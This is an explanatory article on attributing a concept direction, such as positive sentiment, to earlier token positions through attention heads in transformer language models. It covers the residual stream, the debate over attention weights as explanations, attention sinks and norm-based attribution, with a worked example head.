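# Attributing a concept direction to earlier token positions through attention

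## How attention moves a concept between tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each token of the text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) as a vector, a long list of numbers that the network revises step by step. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, in "We loved the film, all of it.", the vector at the full stop can point toward positive sentiment. A full stop doesn't express sentiment itself, so the sentiment came from earlier in the sentence.

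Attribution through attention is a family of methods for finding which earlier tokens supplied a concept and which parts of the network carried it. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into computations that people can follow. They depend on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, moves information between tokens.

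### The residual stream

The standard design is the decoder-only transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out piece by piece. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it:

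vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added at that position. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

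An MLP reads only the residual stream at its own position. At the full stop in the example, an MLP could strengthen or reverse a sentiment that the vector already holds, but it has no access to the vector at "loved". The attention block can access that vector through its attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head reads vectors from other positions and adds a result at its own. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes attention as "the only module that communicates information between positions". A mask ensures that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If something at the full stop depends on the word "loved", one or more attention heads moved that information there.

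That conclusion does not hold for every current model. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 use ordinary attention in a minority of layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, updated at each token, which also carries information between positions. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts that listed eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. They then copied the output of one block of linear-attention layers at the final position into a second prompt that asked about a different key. In 99 percent of cases the model answered the first prompt's question, and copying the block's running state also redirected the answer. Three out of four layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, so an account of its ordinary heads alone would miss some of the information that moves between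 positions. The attribution methods assume a standard transformer, where only attention heads move information between positions.

### A concept as a direction

To ask where a concept came from, one first needs a way of measuring it. The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store properties of their input as directions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested it on templated film reviews with a slot for an adjective such as "incredible" or "horrible". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. Two of their five methods are common throughout the literature:

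- The difference of means averages the vectors from the positive examples, averages those from the negative examples, and subtracts the negative average from the positive one.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns to tell positive vectors from negative ones. Its learned weights form a vector, and that vector gives the direction.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 99.1 percent (100 would mean identical directions). A random direction had a similarity of 0.5 percent with either one. Across all five methods, agreement was weaker, as low as 72.6 percent for one pair, so "the" sentiment direction refers to a group of similar directions.

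Once scaled to length one, the result is the concept direction, v. The concept score at a chosen position and layer is the dot product of the residual stream x with that direction:

concept score = x · v

Tigges and colleagues call this quantity a sentiment activation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) defines it the same way but calls it the probe score.

As a made-up example with two numbers per vector, suppose the positive examples average (5, 2) and the negative ones (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). A residual stream of (2, 4) then has a concept score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0. This is closer to the positive average's score of 5.2 than to the negative average's 0.2. Even the negative average scores above zero, so the sign of a score is weak evidence by itself of whether the concept is present. Comparing scores makes sense only along the same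 direction and at the same layer.

The direction affects the model's output, though much less on natural text than on templated reviews. Tigges and colleagues tested this in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, by pairing positive and negative prompts and swapping only the component of the residual stream along v. With the difference-of-means direction at the best layer, the swap changed the model's preference between positive and negative continuations by 73.9 percent on templated reviews and 27.5 percent on real review sentences. Random directions changed it by less than half a percent on both.

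A high reading is weaker evidence than an intervention of this sort. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight emotion scores from two Qwen2.5 models and predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative with 88.66 and 90.70 percent accuracy. But when they removed the emotion directions from the models' vectors, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than under random changes of matched size. Tracing a concept score to its sources explains how a readable concept got to a position, but not whether the model then relied on it.

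The reading position can be far from the words that express the concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived a direction in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They then read the scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. In one prompt, a user married for ten years says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the lines that follow, about an anniversary party, are the same in both versions. The "happy" score at the colon was substantially higher in the "good" version. On the shared text, the two versions differed little in early layers but clearly in late layers.

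Every token after the changed word is the same in both prompts, so it starts with the same vector. An MLP has no access to other positions, so only attention could have carried the difference forward from "hard" or "good". It could have done so in one step, or one head could have moved the concept to a token in between, from which a later head read it.

### What one head writes

An attention head moves information from a source position, the earlier position that it reads from, to a destination position, the later one that it writes to. ("Reads", "writes" and "attends" are the field's shorthand for matrix multiplications.) A head can also take its own position as a source. Elhage and colleagues break the operation into three steps:

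1. At every source position j, the head multiplies the residual stream by a value matrix. This gives a value vector in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.
2. It adds the value vectors together, each in proportion to an attention weight a_j. At any one destination the weights are positive and sum to one.
3. It multiplies the total by an output matrix, which brings it back to the full width of the residual stream, and adds the result at the destination.

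All of this is linear once the weights are known, so the order of the last two steps makes no difference. One can apply the output matrix to each source separately and do the adding afterward. Call the vector at source j, after both the value matrix and the output matrix, the transformed value f_j. The notation follows *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which writes the transformed vector as f(x). The head's whole output at the destination is then

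head output = Σ_j a_j f_j

where the sum runs over every position up to and including the destination. If a head put all its weight on one source, its output would be exactly that source's f_j. With the weight spread out, each source adds a scaled-down copy of its own transformed value, and nothing is left over. (Models normalize the residual stream before each block, so strictly the head reads a rescaled vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that if one holds the scaling factor constant, the normalization folds into the matrices and the sum keeps its form.)

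The attention heads in a layer run independently. The original description of the transformer stacked their results and applied one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. We can therefore describe what a particular head wrote from a particular source token.

The head computes its attention weights separately, using a query vector formed from the residual stream at the destination and a key vector formed from the residual stream at each source. Each source's score is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights sum to one. A source can therefore lose weight merely because another source's score rose.

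A head's query-key side sets the weights a_j, which determine where the head attends. Its output-value side sets the transformed values f_j, the vectors that the head writes in proportion to those weights. A weight depends on the destination, the source and, through the softmax, all the competing sources, whereas a transformed value depends only on the source position. If a head attended to "loved" with a weight of 0.3 from both the full stop and the word "it", the head would write the same vector from "loved" to both positions.

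Elhage and colleagues illustrate this independence with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights held constant. With attention frozen, each head is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so its output can be split cleanly by source. But freezing the weights leaves unexplained why the head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, argue that on many prompts this reason is the crux of the computation.

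### The question and an example head

Given a concept direction v, a destination position, and a layer at which to read the concept score, the question is which pairs of attention head and source position raised the score at that position and layer.

Even small models have many pairs of heads and source tokens that could contribute to the score. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a score read after the last layer at the twentieth token, each of the 144 heads has 20 possible sources, which gives 2,880 pairs. Some pairs may have lowered the score, so their contributions must be signed. A full accounting of the score must also include the MLPs and the destination token's starting vector.

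The attribution has to name pairs of a head and a source token, because a single head can do different things with different sources. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) splits each head's effect on the predicted word by source token, using prompts such as one asking which sport Kobe Bryant plays. Some heads drew on both the name and the words about playing a sport, and wrote something different from each. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies the same split to the logit of an answer token when the model must retrieve the answer from a long context. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the present question because it divides a linear probe's decision, first among heads and then among source tokens.

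A hypothetical attention head will make the methods easier to compare. Its destination is the full stop at the end of "We loved the film, all of it." The vector v is a direction for positive sentiment. The head gives appreciable weight to four source positions, and its weights on all other positions round to zero.

| Source position | Attention weight a_j | Length of f_j | Dot product of f_j with v |
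|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| "loved" | 0.10 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| "film" | 0.05 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| Comma | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The attention weights come from the query-key side of the head, and the other two columns come from the output-value side. The length of f_j measures the whole vector that a source would write at full attention, while the dot product measures only the part along v. The dot product's absolute value cannot exceed the length. A negative value means that the vector points away from positive sentiment, as it does slightly for "film".

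## Why raw attention weights are a poor guide to the source

A token's contribution to the concept score is its attention weight times the dot product of its transformed value with the concept direction. Reading off the attention weights alone is the simplest way to look for the source of a concept, but it can pick the wrong token because it ignores the dot product. In the example head, the first token gets 70 percent of the attention, but its dot product with the sentiment direction is only 0.02, so it adds 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014 to the score. "Loved" gets 10 percent of the attention, but its dot product is 3.0, so it adds 0.10 × 3.0 = 0.30, about 21 times as much.

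An attention weight gives the share of a source's vector that the head moved, but it doesn't reflect the vector's size or direction. The first token's transformed value has a length of 0.1, so it could add no more than 0.1 to the score even at full attention. In trained heads, high weights often fall on short vectors, which partly offsets the high weight. "Film" has the longest vector in the table, at 8.0, but that vector is almost perpendicular to v, and its small component along v lowers the score. Weights are never negative, so they can't show that a source lowered the concept's score.

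A position's attention weight and transformed value also don't show which word the concept originally came from. The comma, for example, adds 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 to the score, although commas don't express sentiment. Presumably an earlier head had already copied some sentiment there from "loved", and this head then read it at the comma.

### The 2019 debate

In 2019, researchers in natural language processing began debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running vector. The usual choice, a BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so the vector it produces for each word can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Researchers often showed the weights as a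 heatmap over the words and treated the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention heatmaps were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the effect of deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the weights and gradients had an average tau of 0.37. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, the average was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

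Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where moving the attention did change the prediction. They suspected that a few telltale words decide those predictions.

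The example head's four sources together add 0.474 to the concept score. The total would be the same if the head put 38.5 percent of its attention on the comma, 61.5 percent on the first token and none on "loved".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, however the encoder computed those vectors. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of test documents, neither changed the decision.

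They then removed items one after another until the decision flipped, either from the highest weight down or in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight order did. Without an encoder to mix the vectors before the attention layer, the decision flipped after far fewer removals, and the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Weights are more informative about words when each vector still represents one word, which fits the result Jain and Wallace got with their simpler encoder.

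Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for substitute weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts.

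On the four remaining datasets, they trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, although the weights differed less than those from the search on individual texts. They then tested whether the weights meant anything outside the model that had produced them. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation and gave it weights from various sources, with these F1 scores:

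| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

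On all four datasets, the simple classifier performed better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights hold some information about which words matter. The substitute weights were much worse guides than the originals on every dataset except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful, and that the existence of substitutes should make anyone who wants a faithful explanation cautious.

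Substitute weights that would have given the same total matter less for tracing a concept than they seem to, because the aim is to find what a head moved with the weights it actually had. The evidence on rankings is more damaging because it shows that those actual weights often put the sources in the wrong order.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that the debate had overlooked saliency methods, a better option already designed to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. One of these methods multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Others delete words or pass a relevance score backward through the network. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They also have flaws. For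 example, deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers can also apply these methods to a concept score instead of a prediction, which gives a number for each word but doesn't identify the heads that carried the concept.

The numbers from 2019 don't transfer to today's language models. A transformer can have hundreds of heads or more, so there is no single weight on a word, and each position's vector also passes along the residual stream without going through attention. The underlying problems remain, though. A weight still leaves out the vector it multiplies. Mixing is a bigger problem than before because it happens in every layer, so a head in the twentieth layer reads vectors that 19 attention blocks have already updated.

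### Attention sinks

Transformers also have a problem that didn't arise with those classifiers. They have attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that begins every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token received almost 80 percent of the attention on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, where about 80 percent of the heads formed strong sinks. The example head's 70 percent is therefore realistic. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads.

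The first token can't hold information about the text that follows it because of the causal mask. If that token is a fixed marker, its vector is the same in every prompt. A head may attend to it more in one prompt than in another, but the head copies the same vector each time.

A token can draw attention for reasons other than its meaning. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured how much of the later tokens' attention went to the first position in 300 short texts. In layers 4 to 11, the average was 56 percent, and it stayed the same when they erased the first token's identity. It fell to under 2 percent when they replaced the vector that marks position one with the vector for position two. They note that other architectures must form sinks in other ways, since many lack parts of the mechanism they found in GPT-2.

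The usual explanation for sinks is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head with nothing to write must still attend somewhere, and attending to a position with a tiny transformed value adds almost nothing to its output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head writes very little until an apostrophe appears. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports more generally that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is very long.

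Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, the transformed values of those tokens would have to be close to zero. But the model needs those same values to compute the average at the trigger, so it must put nearly all the weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the task with no attention on the first token.

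Sinks also limit how far information spreads. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed in Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. They argue that deep models need some limit like this, because repeated mixing would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. Attention on a sink can therefore be useful to the model without moving any content, and a weight of 0.70 there may mean that the head is adding little to the output.

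Ignoring the first token would not fix the problem. If we drop it from the example head and rescale the other weights, the comma gets 50 percent of the attention, "loved" 33 percent and "film" 17 percent. The comma now ranks first, although "loved" contributes more.

Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. One task required a head to switch off for some tokens, and the other required it to copy one token's information to every position. Both produced heavy attention on a single position. The value vector there shrank to almost nothing in the first task, but in the second it was as long as any other. They found both kinds of sink in large vision transformers, which process images. This is weaker evidence about language models, because their mask prevents the first token from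 collecting information from the rest of the text. But sinks can also form at later tokens, such as punctuation, which can collect information from earlier ones, and we can't tell from the weights alone which kind a sink is.

### Shifting the attention

If attention measured a token's contribution, moving attention toward useful tokens should change what a model does. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected help models retain context. They added a constant to the attention scores of all these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer of four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters.

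At the strongest setting, average attention on these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but from a small base. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight on such a token rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.53 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information their vectors have accumulated, rather than the amount of attention they receive.

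The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that adjusting average attention is a poor way to improve these models. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also applied the same adjustment to every head, so gains in some heads could have offset losses in others. They cite a retrieval test as further evidence, but its main comparison is what one would expect if attention did matter. Attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B than in Llama-3.2-1B, and OPT was also better at recalling a fact from 80 tokens back, with 84 percent against 58.5.

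### Learning which heads to count

The best case for attention weights comes from AT2, a method for finding the parts of a prompt that influenced a model's answer (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*). A token or sentence counts as influential if the answer becomes less likely when the model can't attend to it. Measuring this directly takes many runs of the model for every new prompt, so AT2 estimates it from the attention weights.

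The usual shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn one coefficient for each head:

influence of a source = Σ over heads of (head's coefficient × head's attention to the source)

To learn the coefficients, they ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding a random selection of about half the tokens each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the predicted influences tracked the measured changes in the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

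AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. One test removed the five sources with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the answer became. The other compared predicted and actual effects over many random removals. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. It roughly matched a method that fits a new model of influence for each prompt, using at least 32 runs each time. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

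An example from the AT2 paper shows why averaging attention over heads fails. Given a report of an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, the attention was highest on a token with no obvious connection to the answer. AT2's scores, by contrast, were high on the relevant tokens.

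Attention weights can therefore predict influence well once we know which heads to count. The test conditions also helped, because the candidate sources were parts of the supplied text or of the model's own reasoning. This excludes the marker at the start of the prompt, where sinks are most common. Because the coefficients only have to predict the effect of hiding a token, a head could have a high coefficient because it attends to the right tokens, even if other heads moved the information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that their method misses interactions between tokens.

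AT2 would not correct the example head's ranking. It multiplies all of a head's weights by the same coefficient, so if the coefficient is positive, the first token still ranks above "loved". AT2 improves on averaging by choosing among heads, but ranking the sources within one head requires the vectors that the head moved. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, which scores heads by what they write, includes an attention-only control.

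## Weighting attention by the size of the vector it moves

The simplest correction to raw attention weights is to multiply each one by the length of its source's transformed value:

score of source j = length of a_j f_j = a_j × length of f_j

This is norm-based attribution ("norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length). It measures how large a vector the head added at the destination from each source. For the example head, it gives these scores:

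| Source position | Attention weight a_j | Length of f_j | Length of a_j f_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "loved" | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| "film" | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Comma | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The first token drops from first place to last, so the method has removed the attention sink. "Loved" moves from third to first, tied with "film", even though the vector from "film" points slightly away from positive sentiment.

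### Before or after the output matrix

Norm-based attribution measures the length of a source's vector after applying the value and output matrices. A common variant, usually called value-weighted attention, multiplies the attention weight by the length of the value vector before applying the output matrix. This takes slightly less compute, but it can rank the sources differently because the output matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others.

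Suppose the output matrix doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second. Source A has the value vector (1, 0) and source B has (0, 2). Before the output matrix, B's vector is twice as long as A's. Afterward, the vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so A's is twice as long as B's. With equal attention weights, which source counts as more important would therefore depend on whether length is measured before or after the output matrix.

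The shorter calculation, which measures value vectors before the output matrix, is even less reliable for comparing heads. If we multiplied a head's value matrix by ten and divided its output matrix by ten, its value vectors would be ten times as long, but the head would write the same vectors to the residual stream. Only the length after the output matrix reflects what the head writes.

Researchers use the term "value-weighted attention" for different measures. Tigges and colleagues plotted it for two heads in Pythia-2.8b and found heavy attention to commas that followed phrases such as "John hates parties". They describe the measure as weighting by the length of the value vector and credit it to the paper that introduced norm-based attribution, although that paper's formula includes the output matrix. Other researchers use the term for the length after applying both the value and output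 matrices, so readers have to check each paper's formula.

### Tests on BERT and a translation model

Goro Kobayashi and three colleagues introduced the method in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base, a model that fills in hidden words. Its 144 heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The correction matters only if the transformed values differ in length. In the average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22 percent of the mean, and in the head with the widest spread, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The lengths of the vectors entering the heads varied by only 12 percent, so most of the spread came from the value and output matrices.

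The team then compared vector lengths with attention weights using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.69 for the separator token that ends each paragraph. BERT's heads often put a lot of attention on separators but moved short vectors from them, so the correction removes a systematic error for these tokens. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker that starts each passage, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens, which means that an ordinary word's attention weight gives almost no indication of how long its vector is.

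Rarer words had longer vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, while attention weight had a correlation of 0.06. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Kobayashi's team took this to mean that BERT reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which makes sense because words like "the" give little information about a text. Norm-based scores therefore tend to favor rare words, whichever concept we are tracing.

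A translation experiment compared the method with word alignments made by people. The team trained transformers to translate German into English and used attention to guess which German word corresponded to each English word, picking either the German word with the highest attention weight or the one with the largest weighted vector. Because the model produces one English word at a time, they tried matching the German word both to the English word the model had just read and to the one it was about to write. The error rates below, in percent, are averages over five training runs.

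| Method | Word just read | Word about to be written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Weighted vector lengths, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Attention weights, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Weighted vector lengths, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |

Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent, so the best layer was competitive with them. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which received a lot of attention but had short vectors.

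Finding the best layer normally requires the human alignments. For the word just read, choosing the layer with the largest weighted vectors on average also found it, again with an error rate of 25.0 percent. For the word about to be written, the same rule picked a layer whose large vectors matched the human alignments poorly, with an error rate of 83.0 percent.

### Adding the rest of the layer

An attention head adds its output to the vector already at the destination. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to include that vector and layer normalization, which rescales the sum after each addition in BERT. If we hold the scaling factor at its value from the actual run, the parts from each source still add up exactly to the total, apart from a fixed vector that doesn't depend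 on the text.

They summarized the result as a mixing ratio. For each position, they added everything that came from other positions and measured the length of the resulting vector. They did the same for everything from the position itself. The ratio is the first length divided by the sum of both lengths.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
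| Lengths of the vectors moved by attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the vector already at the position | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By far the largest drop comes from including the vector already at the position, which is much longer than the vector attention adds. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why other researchers could remove or overwrite many of BERT's attention patterns with little harm.

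A concept can come from earlier positions even when the mixing ratio is low. The vector at a full stop, for example, can be long because it encodes the punctuation mark, its position in the text and much else. Attention could add a vector a fifth as long and still supply all of the sentiment.

*GlobEnc* (2022) also included the second normalization in each BERT layer, the one after the MLP, in the analysis. It found that the two normalizations counteract each other, so including only one would distort the results. The final row of the table doesn't directly apply to most current language models, which normalize the vector before each block instead of after adding the block's output.

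The MLP is harder to include. The vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens, and the MLP can strengthen one token's share relative to another's. Because the MLP is nonlinear, its output for a sum of vectors differs from the sum of its outputs for each vector. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a function's output among its inputs by following the output as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. For a single neuron in the MLP, each source's share of the output is proportional to its contribution to the neuron's input, and the shares add up exactly to the output.

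They applied this to 11 BERT and RoBERTa models and two small decoder-only models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million). To measure how much each component changed the ranking of token pairs, they took one minus the Spearman correlation between the pairs' scores before and after it, so 0 means that the ranking didn't change. The MLP changed the ranking by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Among other things, it strengthened links between pieces of the same word and between words in a fixed phrase.

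Later steps undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two largely restored the earlier ranking. The next normalization then shrank the few entries responsible for most of the change. When the team ignored the 1 percent of entries that the normalization shrinks most, the MLP's effect fell to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2. Leaving out the MLP may therefore matter less than its initial effect suggests, at least for the overall ranking in these small models. But a concept score depends on a single direction, and an MLP could change a vector substantially along that direction without much effect on its length.

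### Recent language models

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) ran the best test on larger decoder-only models, using versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every head, they scored each token by its average importance to the positions that could attend to it. They then set the transformed values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the importance measure is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it very little.

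Raw attention weights did worst, and multiplying them by the length of the transformed value vector helped. The paper's own measure did best. It takes only the part of each weighted vector that lies along the attention block's total output, and accounting for direction in this way brought the largest improvement of any step. These tests used the size of that part and ignored whether it pointed with the output or against it.

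These results exclude attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. By the test's standard, that would count in favor of raw weights. But the collapse shows only that the models need their sinks, not that sinks carry information about the text.

Short vectors can still matter. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a vector with a low norm isn't necessarily irrelevant, because nearly every position attends to the sink and so receives the same small addition. Such an addition could shift the baseline of a concept score.

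Weighting by length doesn't always push the sink to the bottom. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) weighted attention by the length of the value vector before the output matrix to find the top source for each head in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In the median head, the first token's value vector was only 5 to 30 percent as long as a typical one, but the first token was still most often the top source in about 60 percent of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51 percent in Gemma-7B. If a head puts 98 percent of its attention on a sink, the sink can outrank every other token even if its vector is a tenth of the usual length. Such a head usually writes very little, so it helps to compare scores across heads as well as within them.

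### Direction, sign and cancellation

The main limit of norm-based attribution is that a vector's length doesn't show how much of it lies along the sentiment direction. The weighted vectors for "loved" and "film" both have a length of 0.40, so the method scores them equally. However, the component along the sentiment direction is 0.30 for "loved" and −0.02 for "film". Nearly all of the vector for "film" represents something else, perhaps the topic of the sentence.

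This weighting also doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the concept score. If "hated" replaced "loved" and its transformed value had the same length but pointed the opposite way, its weighted score would still be 0.40, but it would lower the concept score by 0.30.

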